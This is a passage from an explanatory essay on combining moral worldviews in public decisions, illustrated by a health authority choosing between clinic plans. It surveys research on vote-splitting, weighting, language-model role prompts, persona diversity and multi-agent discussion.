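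Giving each of the 15 entries in the hierarchy an equal vote would involve a similar hidden choice. Each family has five entries, so each family would get a third of the vote. Care ethics, which Aijaz and colleagues file under virtue ethics, would get one fifteenth. If they had made it a fourth family with an equal share, it would get a quarter.

Weights help only if the aggregation rule reflects them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives an example in which an agent must decide whether to switch a runaway trolley to another track. The agent has 40 per cent credence in deontology, which opposes switching, and 60 per cent in utilitarianism, which supports it. Each theory gets a voting budget equal to its credence and can cast votes equal to the square root of that budget. Utilitarianism therefore casts √0.6, or about 0.77, votes and deontology casts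 √0.4, or about 0.63, so the agent switches.

The designer then notices two forms of deontology and gives each 20 per cent. Both still oppose switching, but together they can cast 2√0.2, or about 0.89, votes, so the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the problem of theory individuation.

The health case has the same weakness. With the table's weights as budgets, plan B gets √0.25 + √0.20, or about 0.95 votes, and plan A gets √0.40, or about 0.63. If three variants of utilitarianism share its 0.40 equally, plan A gets 3√(0.40/3), or about 1.10 votes, and wins.

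Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy is to give every theory the same budget and multiply its votes by its credence afterwards. If a theory is split into three variants that each have a third of its credence and vote as it did, together they have exactly the influence it had. The authority can do the same by setting a weight for each family and dividing it among the variants. In the count by seats, the three utilitarians would each have a third of a vote, and B would again win 2 to 1 to 1.

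But someone has to decide which worldviews belong to which family. Suppose the authority adopts the three families in the hierarchy, gives each one vote, and puts its rights-based worldview under deontology and its care-based one under virtue ethics. A philosopher could defend putting the egalitarian worldview under either deontology or consequentialism. If the authority puts it under deontology, each plan gets one vote. If the authority puts it under consequentialism, it shares that family's vote with the utilitarian worldview, and B wins with 1.5 votes against 1 for C and 0.5 for A.

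Another remedy is to measure how similar the worldviews are and have similar ones share weight automatically. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) worked out how to do this for benchmarks that contain several nearly identical tests. The user supplies a measure of distance between any two items, and a formula assigns the weights. Every item gets some weight, close neighbours get similar weights, small changes to an item change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy affects only the weights of nearby items.

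They did not require a group of near-copies to keep exactly the same total weight as the original, because this leads to odd results. For example, suppose one worldview stands alone and three others are almost identical, with two of them even closer to each other than to the third. Under that rule, the lone worldview would get a half, the third near-copy a quarter and the closest two an eighth each. The third near-copy would have twice the weight of either of the other two because of a barely noticeable difference.

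Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user, and this choice is difficult. If the health authority used the obvious measure, the straight-line distance between two rows of scores, the egalitarian and rights-based rows would be about 22 points apart, and the utilitarian row would be more than 120 from every other. A method that treated the closest pair as duplicates would merge the two supporters of plan B, leaving one vote for each plan. The two worldviews would lose a vote because they agree, even though they agree for independent reasons. The authority should measure distance over a large set of test cases, settled in advance, including some where the treaty lapses and some where the remote community is the healthier one.

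Some aggregation rules are unaffected by duplicate worldviews. Maximin ranks plans by their lowest score, so it picks C, whose lowest score is 50, over A and B, whose lowest scores are 0. Adding a hundred utilitarians with the same scores wouldn't change that choice. Maximin's weakness is that adding a single worldview with a very low score for C could change it.

Independence of clones is a well-known property of voting rules that protects against duplicate options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains it as the requirement that adding a near-copy of an alternative should not change the outcome. It would protect the authority from someone who split plan A into two almost identical screening plans, but it would not solve the problem of the three utilitarians, because they are duplicate voters.

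### The case for a fixed set

If people can add worldviews after seeing the scores, anyone who wants a particular result has a reason to add ones that favor it. For example, a director who prefers screening could argue late in the process, without falsifying anything, that utilitarianism has three important variants and that each should be counted. Publishing the list beforehand makes this much harder. Medical researchers register their analysis before they see the data for the same reason.

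A fixed set also makes decisions comparable. If plan B wins this year and a similar clinic loses next year, an auditor can look for the score or fact that changed. If the set changed every year, the auditor couldn't tell whether the result differed because of the evidence or because of the worldviews used.

The weights also need to stay fixed. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that adjust credences to context can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must as well. This could happen if the weights differ between options. If plan D's rights-based score in the earlier example were lowered to 45, its scores would be 55, 65, 45 and 90, and every worldview would prefer plan C. If the authority treated C as a treaty question and gave the rights-based worldview all the weight, C would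 score 50. If it treated D as a question of care and gave the care-based worldview all the weight, D would score 90, and the authority would choose D even though all four worldviews consider it worse.

Lee and colleagues vary the frameworks from case to case rather than keeping them fixed, arguing that the appropriate framework depends on the dilemma. Their method, MET, gives a language model 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, including theories, value systems and ways of handling conflict, and the model selects the most relevant ones for each situation and language.

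Selection alone gave mixed results. Across the researchers' benchmarks, the average score for matching the intended answers rose by 0.81 points for one small model and fell by 0.46 and 3.46 for two others. All three improved on their starting scores once the researchers also trained them to reason with the grounds. In one case, about an Oregon fire chief who thought his crew could keep the wood from trees they had felled, an untrained model selected ten grounds, explicitly used two and decided firmly that punishing him was right, although the intended answer was "ambiguous". If the health authority worked this way, only the worldviews the model happened to use would affect the decision.

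### The case against

The same research partly supports the other side, because the grounds that helped most differed systematically between cultures. A set of worldviews that works well for one population may therefore work badly for another, and keeping the set fixed would make that mismatch permanent.

Fixing a list also excludes people whose views are not on it. A hospital board that chose four respectable worldviews in 1850 might well have left out every view that gave women an equal say. A permanently fixed list could not incorporate the moral progress that MacAskill thinks we should hope to make.

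A more subtle problem is that a worldview can be on the list in a form that its adherents wouldn't recognise. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this "ontological flattening": the conversion of situated, contested and historically specific meanings into a restricted technical category that people treat as neutral and find hard to contest. He sets four conditions:

1. The original concept is contested, or depends on its context or history.
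2. The system fixes it as a restricted category, measure or rule.
3. Disagreement and context disappear, or become noise.
4. The people affected have no real power to challenge or revise the result.

All classification loses something. Mushkani accepts such simplification if its scope is limited, its reasons are documented, dissent survives and affected people can appeal. One of his examples is a two-year project in which community groups described what makes public spaces inclusive, so that a model could generate better images of them. Participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images, and their majority judgements became training targets. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old model's, but many comparisons were neutral. Mushkani notes that a neutral answer could mean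 balanced trade-offs, too little visual evidence or a disagreement that nobody should force into a preference. His examples come from his own related projects, and he doesn't claim that they show how common flattening is.

The health authority has probably met the first two conditions. Its rights-based worldview treats the treaty as a debt, so plan C, which honours half of it, scores 50. The remote community might see the treaty as a continuing relationship between two peoples, in which half a clinic is an insult and deserves a 5. Or it might object to a list that treats promises and care as separate worldviews. The hierarchy of 15 could raise similar complaints, since some scholars read Confucianism as an ethics of roles rather than a form of virtue ethics. Adding more worldviews wouldn't solve this, because the new ones could be just as badly defined.

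### Revising the set, and who gets to

A sensible compromise is to fix the set of worldviews for each decision and revise it between decisions by a published procedure. The authority would number each version, explain why it included or left out each worldview, and accept objections at any time. On scheduled dates it would review the objections, publish any changes, and re-evaluate some past decisions to show what difference the new set makes.

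Sometimes people will notice halfway through a decision that the list omits an important worldview. The authority shouldn't quietly add it. It can finish with the old list, record the objection beside the result and send the objection to the next review. If the omission is too serious for that, the authority can start again with a new version of the list, rescore every plan and publish both results. Anyone who suspects that the worldview was added to get a preferred result can then see what it changed.

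The procedure also has to settle who may demand a revision. Mushkani uses "procedural standing" for the ability to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system, as distinct from merely supplying it with data. By that test, a survey of the remote community gives it no standing at all. Different people have a claim over different parts of the list:

- People who hold a worldview should be able to correct its description, and the authority should need a published reason to overrule them.
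- Residents should have a say over which worldviews are included when the weights measure representation.
- Anyone should be able to submit an argument when the weights are credences, since a good argument doesn't depend on who makes it.
- Somebody should have the job of speaking for those who can't take part, such as young children and future patients.

The director should not have the final say, because she also chooses the plan. The remote community should not have a veto over the whole list either, because it stands to gain a clinic. These arrangements would be slow, which is another reason to revise the list between decisions.

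### Whether to exclude some worldviews

If anyone can propose a worldview, someone will eventually propose one that many people find abhorrent, such as one that treats the health of a despised caste as less important. If the weights on worldviews are credences, a director who is confident that this view is wrong can give it almost no weight, but if the weights measure representation, excluding it requires a public justification.

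Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, defend exclusion in the related case of training AI systems. They want a non-negotiable floor that makes competence the objective and treats factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on how a system pursues it. They welcome pluralism only above this floor, in conventions such as language and formality and in genuine trade-offs such as growth against conservation.

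Kazeev and Phan begin their case with UNICEF estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A system that reproduced such values would help perpetuate them. They add that leading pluralist proposals already exclude unreasonable or hateful answers, so a floor exists anyway and its supporters should state it openly.

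Kazeev and Phan expect pluralists to object that the floor comes from one culture and that nobody voted for it. They concede that any defence they give is rooted in a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popular preference. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by outcomes, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by how predictably rules apply. On the lack of a vote, they reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They would publish versions of the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge them.

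Mushkani's paper, from the same workshop, doesn't discuss Kazeev and Phan's, but it suggests a stronger pluralist reply: somebody still has to choose an external benchmark and define its terms. For example, whether a medical programme is competent depends on which outcomes count, and Kazeev and Phan themselves treat a disputed choice of outcome as a legitimate trade-off.

The floor may also let in the views its defenders most want to exclude. They say that views on gender roles have no external benchmark. They also count a value as a legitimate trade-off if no benchmark settles it and a system could take either side while remaining accurate, competent, honest and lawful. An honest sexist in a country with sexist laws might pass that test. Excluding his view would require a substantive commitment to equality, which is harder to present as culturally neutral.

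In the health case, accuracy and honesty are the least controversial parts of the floor. They apply to judgements from all four worldviews, and would rule out any claim that the clinic has doctors when it has none. Lawfulness is more controversial because it could remove options. If breaking the treaty is unlawful, plan A is excluded before scoring begins. The utilitarian first choice then becomes C, and in a first-choice vote using the original weights, C beats B by 0.55 to 0.45. With A available, B would have won with 0.45, so a rule meant to protect the treaty would have deprived the community of its full clinic.

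If honouring only half the treaty is unlawful too, B is the only plan left. The rights-based worldview, with a weight of only 0.20, would have determined the choice through the floor, leaving no plans to compare under the other three. That might be the right outcome, since governments should keep their treaties. But the authority should then say that it has a legal duty to build the clinic, rather than present the decision as the result of consulting four worldviews.

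## Getting a separate judgement from each worldview

Once the health authority has settled its list of worldviews, it needs all three plans judged under each of the four worldviews. It can use people, a formula or a language model to do this, and its choice affects whether the four rows of scores are four separate judgements.

### What to ask for

The authority needs at least a ranking from each judge. But a ranking of B, then C, then A doesn't show whether C is nearly as good as B or nearly as bad as A. Scores from 0 to 100 do show this, as long as the authority tells every judge what 0 and 100 mean.

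A score of 0 could mean that a plan is the worst of the options or that it is forbidden, so the authority should ask about deal-breakers separately and let a judge answer "none" or "this worldview doesn't settle the matter".

If each judge gives reasons, an outsider can check whether the judgement comes from the worldview. If a rights-based judge prefers the clinic because it would save the most lives, the ranking is right only by luck. The outsider can also ask which single fact would most change the ranking. A rights-based judge should name the treaty, and an answer about waiting times would suggest that the judge was applying some other standard.

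### Four sources of judgements

The authority could ask people who hold each worldview. They can supply everything on this list, and they can object to the question, for example by saying that no honest rights-based evaluation would treat half a treaty as an option. But they are the slowest and most expensive source, because the authority has to find them, brief them and usually pay them.

One adherent per worldview isn't enough. Ali and colleagues measured how far raters from the same social group agreed about whether a model's answers were toxic. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among White raters and 0.44 among Black raters. People who share a moral doctrine may agree more than people who share an ethnicity, but the authority would still want several egalitarians,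 and it should keep the spread of their scores as well as the median. Adherents may also exaggerate. Someone who badly wants the full clinic has a reason to give plan C a 0 instead of an honest 50.

Explicit scoring models, like the Moral Parliament Tool, calculate a score from settings that anyone can inspect. Other scoring models learn from examples. Sorensen trained one called Value Kaleidoscope, which takes a situation and a value described in words, then estimates whether the value is relevant and what judgement it supports. He found that its output changed with the details of the situation and helped to explain why people disagree. Building a scoring model takes most of the effort, and using it for each further decision takes little. But a formula leaves out any consideration that has no setting, and a learned model reproduces the values in its training data. Sorensen ran a human study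 to find out whose values his data represented.

Prompting one language model in several roles is the cheapest way to get rankings, scores, reasons and deal-breakers together. Twenty answers from each of four roles make only 80 short outputs. But because one model writes all 80, the same tendencies may shape its judgements in every role.

Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023), in *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, gave GPT-4 and other models of the time 100 everyday dilemmas and asked them to recommend an action based on Western secular, Abrahamic or spiritual principles. About 75 per cent of the principles the models chose were Western. They also asked the models whether a given justification made an immoral action acceptable, for example whether commitment to God made it acceptable to abandon children at hospitals. The GPT-3.5 models were more likely to approve an immoral action if the prompt presented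 it as religious. So a model may neglect a worldview when it has a choice, but also be too lenient towards actions justified in that worldview's name. These models are obsolete, but both faults are easy to test for in a current one.

The last method gives each role a different underlying model. This avoids relying on one model's habits and costs little more to run, though the authority needs access to several developers' systems. But models from different developers may have learned from similar data, so they can share the same faults. The choice of which model plays which role can also affect the scores without anyone noticing. If the model in the utilitarian role gives harsher scores than the others, its harshness will look like a feature of utilitarianism. The authority can guard against this by having every model play every role. With four models and four roles, this takes 16 judgements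 and shows whether the scores depend on the role or the model.

### A prompt for one worldview

A prompt for the rights-based role might read like this:

> Judge three health plans using only the worldview below. Do not balance it against other views or guess what most people would say.
>
> Worldview: The authority must first give people what it owes them. A larger benefit to others does not cancel a debt. Promises to a community bind the authority even when they are inconvenient.
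>
> Facts: [the same fact sheet for every role]
>
> Plans: [the three plans, in random order]
>
> Give: (1) the reasons that matter most under this worldview; (2) any plan it forbids, or "none"; (3) a ranking, with ties if necessary; (4) a score for each plan from 0 (meets none of this worldview's demands) to 100 (meets all of them); (5) the one fact that would most change the ranking. If the worldview does not settle a question, say so.

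The model's judgement depends mostly on how the prompt describes the worldview. If the prompt contained only the label "rights-based", the model would have to supply the content itself, and it might draw on property rights or a right to healthcare before the treaty. People who hold the worldview should approve the description before anyone uses it.

Each role needs its own session. A language model's output depends on the text already in its context, so if one prompt asks for all four judgements, an egalitarian judgement written after the utilitarian one may shift towards or away from it. Human adherents should likewise submit their forms before they meet.

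The authority should collect judgements first, mainly because it can add discussion later but can't remove its effects. If the care-based score for plan B is 60 before a discussion and 40 afterwards, the authority can ask what caused the change. With only the second score, it can't tell whether the care-based judge heard a good argument or gave in. New facts are different. If one judge notices that the clinic has no staff, the authority should correct the fact sheet and ask all four judges again.

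### Measuring the distance between roles

Separate sessions prevent roles from influencing one another, but they don't stop one model from giving much the same answers in every role. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this happens with cultural roles. They used 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, leaving out 37 about the specifics of daily life. They prompted each model to answer as a respondent from a particular country, using the typical values of that culture. The study covered 19 cultures and 18 underlying models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini.

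Their measure of value diversity starts with two roles. If x and y are the roles' lists of answers, the distance between them is

Div(x, y) = √(Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²) / √(ΣΔₖ²)

where k runs over the questions and Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k, such as 3 on a four-point scale. The result is 0 if the roles give identical answers and 1 if they are at opposite ends of every scale. Xu and colleagues multiply it by 100. Pairwise diversity is the average over all pairs of roles.

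The same formula works on the health authority's table if we treat each of the three plans as a question with a largest possible difference of 100. The utilitarian scores are 100, 0 and 60, and the egalitarian scores are 10, 100 and 70. The differences are 90, 100 and 10, so the top of the fraction is √(8,100 + 10,000 + 100), or about 134.9. The bottom is √(3 × 100²), or about 173.2. The distance is therefore 77.9.

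| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian and egalitarian | 77.9 |
| Utilitarian and rights-based | 81.9 |
| Utilitarian and care-based | 71.2 |
| Egalitarian and rights-based | 12.9 |
| Egalitarian and care-based | 29.4 |
| Rights-based and care-based | 37.0 |

The average is 51.7. If a model gave the same three scores in all four roles, it would be 0.

The average distance across all pairs can be high just because one role is far from the others, as the utilitarian is here. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate structural diversity, which averages only the shortest set of links that connects all the roles. In the table, those links are 12.9, 29.4 and 71.2, which average 37.8. This is lower than the all-pairs average of 51.7 because the other three worldviews are close together.

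### What Xu and colleagues found

The main experiment used five roles: Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealander. For comparison, Xu and colleagues took the most common human answer to each question in each of the five countries and calculated the distances between those answers, which gave a score of 44.07. When one model played all five roles, scores ranged from 20.44 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all below the human score. The gap was wider on structural diversity, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.60 and humans scored 39.37.

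Newer models didn't consistently score higher. Qwen scores rose with each version, but Llama scores fell across three versions from 34.98 to 23.60, and GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, below the older GPT-5 mini at 31.43.

Some of the measured diversity is noise, because a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. To estimate the noise, the researchers assigned the Chinese role to all five places and measured the "diversity" again. The main text gives a range of 6.98 to 15.21 for nine models, although the appendix lists one pairwise score of 4.57. Xu and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to simply subtract these numbers from the original scores. If the noise were independent, its square and the square of the real distance would add up to the square of the score, so a score of 30 with noise of 12 would imply a real distance of about √(30² − 12²), or 27.5. This correction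 is smaller than simple subtraction would give, but it still widens the gap with humans, whose most common answers come from large samples and contain little noise of this kind.

Models that portrayed each culture more accurately were not clearly better at keeping the cultures apart. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy as "alignment", the closeness of each role's answers to the most common answers in its country. Across the 18 models, alignment and diversity had a correlation of −0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

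A model can score each role fairly accurately and still lose the differences between roles. Suppose the correct scores for two roles are 40 and 60 and the model gives both a 50. Each score is only 10 points out, but the 20-point difference between the roles has disappeared. Grok 3 came fairly close to this pattern, with high alignment and a diversity of only 25.18, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most diverse roles but was less accurate. If every role were perfectly accurate, diversity would equal the human figure, but at ordinary levels of accuracy, roles can still merge considerably.

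Mixing models helped a little. With 18 models available for each of five roles, there are 18⁵, or about 1.89 million, combinations, and the researchers evaluated them all. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points more than the best single model, but still more than six points below the human figure. Another combination improved on a comparable single model by 3.18 points in diversity and 1.21 in alignment. These are the best results from so many combinations that they probably include some luck, and an authority that picked four models without such a search should expect smaller gains.

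Choosing different cultures didn't solve the problem either. For three recent models, Xu and colleagues tried all 11,628 ways of picking five cultures from the 19. The most diverse set scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model. When they increased the number of roles from 2 to 19, the gap with human societies grew.

They then had each role answer the questions again after seeing the other four roles' previous answers, without any reasons. The prompt said that the role might consider these answers. After one round, diversity fell in all six systems tested, by an average of 1.27 points. If exposure had no effect, diversity would fall in all six by chance about 1 time in 64. The fall is small, and some of it may come from roles answering less randomly rather than from a change in the values they express. But over five rounds no system returned to its original diversity, and some continued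 to lose it. Studies of debate, where roles also exchange reasons, provide evidence about how discussion affects judgements more generally.

The final experiment tested whether diversity affects a group's choices. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money. Xu and colleagues wrote 13 projects, one for each area of the survey, including security, health, migration and the environment. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they compared the least diverse set of five cultures with the most diverse set. Each role chose four projects in each of 20 runs, giving 400 approvals per set. The least diverse set concentrated its approvals on a few projects, while the most diverse set spread them much more widely. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model showed the same trend.

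But the two sets contained different cultures, so the result doesn't prove that diversity itself widened the choice. Xu and colleagues call it descriptive for this reason. The projects also came from the same survey the researchers used to pick the sets, so some connection is unsurprising. They add that the voting and the exchanges between roles were much simpler than real ones, and that the survey answers date from 2017 to 2020.

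The study gives the health authority good reason not to assume that four role prompts produce four independent judgements. It doesn't show how much the judgements from the authority's own roles would differ. Utilitarian and rights-based roles may be easier for a model to separate than national ones, because utilitarianism is a doctrine with fairly clear implications for screening and clinics, while people of one nationality, such as Nigerians, hold many different moral views.

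### How training could make the roles alike

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave well, a stage known as post-training. There is now considerable evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced the narrowing through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The researchers tested 13 versions with seven billion parameters on 15 tasks, generated 16 answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

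| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity while imitating examples from only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider set of sources and kept more diversity at that stage, then lost more when it learned from preferences. Instruct also began this training from a copy of Think that had already lost diversity, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all of its diversity, but it solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93 per cent for Think.

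The loss was especially severe on questions about values. Think lost 78 per cent of the original diversity on PRISM, a dataset unrelated to Diamond's system. Telling the model to answer without first writing out its reasoning didn't meaningfully restore diversity on any task, so users can't undo the loss by changing that setting.

Less variety can be an improvement if the missing answers were wrong. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with the diversity of the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. If narrowing only removed mistakes, the correct answers would remain as varied as before. This was nearly true on one programming test, where less than 10 per cent of the loss was among correct answers. The share was 38 per cent on another programming test, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Moral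 questions have no answer key, so nobody can divide the 78 per cent in this way. Some of the lost answers may have been incoherent, and others may have been minority views.

This experiment measured repeated answers to one question, without assigning roles. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) is closer to the authority's situation because it simulated populations of different individuals. None of the models tested matched human diversity, and models with additional training on human or AI feedback were generally less diverse than models that had only learned to follow instructions.

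Feedback can also transmit one group's values. Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Every rater judged answers from the same collection, so differences in subject matter couldn't explain the results. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale of emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. Copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.6 points. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than copies trained on men's. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, did the scoring, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time.

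These effects are modest but consistent across the seven models. So if a developer's raters come mostly from one group, some of that group's judgements will probably become the model's default, which may then influence every role the model plays.

Developers can lose further information when they merge disagreeing ratings. In the same study, using all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes. Averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by 0.229, picking one rater at random by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. The extra data from using every rating can't fully explain the advantage over majority votes, because averaging leaves only one rating per answer and did almost as well. A very different rating from a minority changes the average but not the majority vote.

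If all the answers raters compare reflect similar values, their choices can't show that one rater is more traditional or more egalitarian than another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that this is why the usual ways of collecting comparisons fail to teach models diverse preferences. It proposes a way of choosing more varied answers for people to compare, which helped models trained with standard methods learn those preferences.

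Together, these studies make it plausible that training makes roles more alike, but none of them tracks the distance between a single model's moral roles through post-training. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared.

### Whether human differences are exaggerated

Part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found may come from representing each population by its most common answer. Suppose that 51 per cent of people in one country answer 1 on a four-point question and 49 per cent answer 4, while in another country the proportions are reversed. The average answers are 2.47 and 2.53, so the populations are almost the same. But their most common answers are 1 and 4, as far apart as the scale allows. The human figure of 44.07 could include many differences exaggerated in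 this way.

Xu and colleagues can reply that they also asked the models for typical answers, so both sides of the comparison are simplified. They concede that a single answer from a model is a rougher estimate of the typical view than the most common answer in a large survey. Majority answers can also hide differences. If 51 per cent of one country and 95 per cent of another choose the same answer, the measured distance is 0. Recalculating the human figure from average answers, or from the whole spread of answers, would show which error is larger.

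Other studies also support the general finding. Ali and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* likewise found that models relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Xu and colleagues are therefore more likely to have overestimated the gap than to have found one that doesn't exist.

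### Whether better prompts would help

Xu and colleagues deliberately used minimal prompts, because they wanted to measure what the models already associated with each culture. An authority can write better ones. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines survey predictions for the United States and Germany, reports that the importance of choosing the right attributes is one of the few consistent findings about such prompts. The value profiles that Sorensen writes from people's past judgements keep more than 70 per cent of the information in those judgements that helps predict new ones. This suggests that prompts should describe what a person values as well as who they are.

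Extra detail doesn't help if it doesn't affect the model's answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. As each person, the models rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave exactly the same rating for every person on 17 of the scenarios. On average it used the equivalent of only 1.2 of the five options, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same answer. Another model, CoSER-Llama-8B, used the equivalent of 4.27.

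That second figure looks much better, but political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's moral ratings. Many of the answers therefore differed in ways unrelated to politics. The researchers had no human ratings for these scenarios, so the correct percentage is unknown, and some of the scenarios may have little to do with politics. Still, an authority that sees varied scores should not assume that the worldviews caused them. It should run each role several times and check that the scores differ more between roles than within one.

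Better training may do more than better prompts. Models tend to follow examples of a person's judgements less well after ordinary instruction training than before it. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models on many tasks where the right answer depends on whose judgement or which set of possibilities the examples represent. The resulting models predicted answers better than the original models in 14 of 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks and tied in the other. On free-text tasks, they mostly matched the originals. The loss of flexibility is therefore at least partly reversible. However, Xiao and colleagues found that models invented people with a narrower range of personalities after being trained for role-play.

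Their study included none of the largest GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and it used fictional individuals rather than doctrines. A model that fails to apply one of 26 attributes might still follow a three-sentence description of rights-based ethics when the prompt contains nothing else to follow. The authority would have to test this on its own roles.

### Why greater distance isn't always better

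Faithful accounts of two worldviews may be similar, as the egalitarian and rights-based rows are in the health authority's table. If the authority treated diversity as a target, it might ask the model to make such roles disagree more.

Models can easily comply by producing caricatures. Xiao and colleagues also gave their invented people a personality questionnaire and checked whether, for example, those described as highly extraverted scored above those described as introverted. The models whose invented people matched their descriptions most reliably also exaggerated the gap between high and low scorers. Psychologists measure such gaps in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores within a group, and regard a gap of 2 as huge. Every model with a reliability score above 0.9 produced an average gap of more than 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. A moral equivalent would be a utilitarian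 who cares nothing about broken promises, even when breaking them destroys the trust a health service depends on.

The authority should therefore check accuracy and distance separately. To check accuracy, it can show adherents of each worldview a mix of unlabelled judgements, some written by other adherents and some by the model, and ask them to mark any that misrepresent their view. To check distance, it can tell every role that the treaty has lapsed and change nothing else. If the egalitarian score for plan B falls along with the rights-based one, the authority should rewrite the prompts or ask people instead.

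## Letting the worldviews discuss before they decide

Once the health authority has a separate judgement from each worldview, it can combine them immediately or let the worldviews respond to one another first. There are four main arrangements:

- With independent judgement, no role sees another's answer and the authority combines the first scores.
- In a simultaneous exchange, all the roles answer, read one another's answers, and then all answer again at the same time.
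- When the roles speak in turn, each one reads what the earlier speakers wrote before it answers.
- In a moderated discussion, a moderator reads all the positions, drafts a compromise and asks the roles to respond to it.

In discussion, each of the authority's four roles has to work out what its own worldview recommends, so the roles are answering different questions. Three doctors who disagree about a diagnosis are all answering the same question, so agreement among them is some sign of progress, but this doesn't carry over to the roles. A care-based role that adopts utilitarianism has stopped doing its job, however good the arguments were. A director who finds those arguments convincing can raise her credence in utilitarianism at the next review, but the care-based scores should stay as they are. A role should change its scores only if it learns a fact, realises that it misapplied its own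 worldview, or has a new plan to consider.

### What discussion can add

Suppose the care-based judge knows that the remote community's only nurse has left, and the rights-based judge knows that the treaty sets a deadline. If they never talk, each will score the plans without the other's information.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, gave teams of language models tasks in which each member had some of the clues and only the combined clues revealed the right answer. These tasks are a good test of whether discussion brings out missed facts, although they did not involve moral questions.

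The researchers also built a mathematical model of when a team can recover from a wrong majority. Suppose an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its dissent with probability c, and an agent that hides its dissent also comes to accept the majority's answer privately with probability a. Voiced dissent moves opinion towards the right answer at a net rate γ. If almost everyone starts out wrong, the share of agents who are right is multiplied each round by 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ. This share grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, that is, if c is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the team can recover if its members hide their dissent less than about 55 per cent of the time.

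In experiments with nine models, teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide less and gain more, but honesty wasn't always enough. Models that reasoned at length before answering often voiced their dissent, but they privately adopted the majority's answer and shared mainly evidence that supported their own answer. Switching this reasoning off increased the gain from discussion.

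The model works only for questions that have a right answer, because otherwise nobody can say which changes count as corrections. It therefore applies to whether the clinic has a nurse, but not to whether a treaty matters more than life-years.

Discussion can also answer objections. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about a system called ADEPT, describes two simulated panels on who should get ventilators in a pandemic. Language models played the six roles on each panel. They made opening statements, replied to each other and voted in secret on four policies. Both panels included a consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. The other two members were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist on the first panel, and a Kantian and a legal adviser on the second.

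On the first panel, the nurse and the consequentialist voted to give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, and to take a ventilator away from a patient whose outlook became much worse. On the second, the legal adviser argued that this could break UK law, and the nurse and the consequentialist voted instead for a policy that ranked patients by prognosis and settled ties with a weighted lottery. The virtue ethicist stopped supporting the lottery policy and joined the Kantian in opposing any withdrawal of ventilators. The lottery policy won 4–2 on both panels, but with different supporters.

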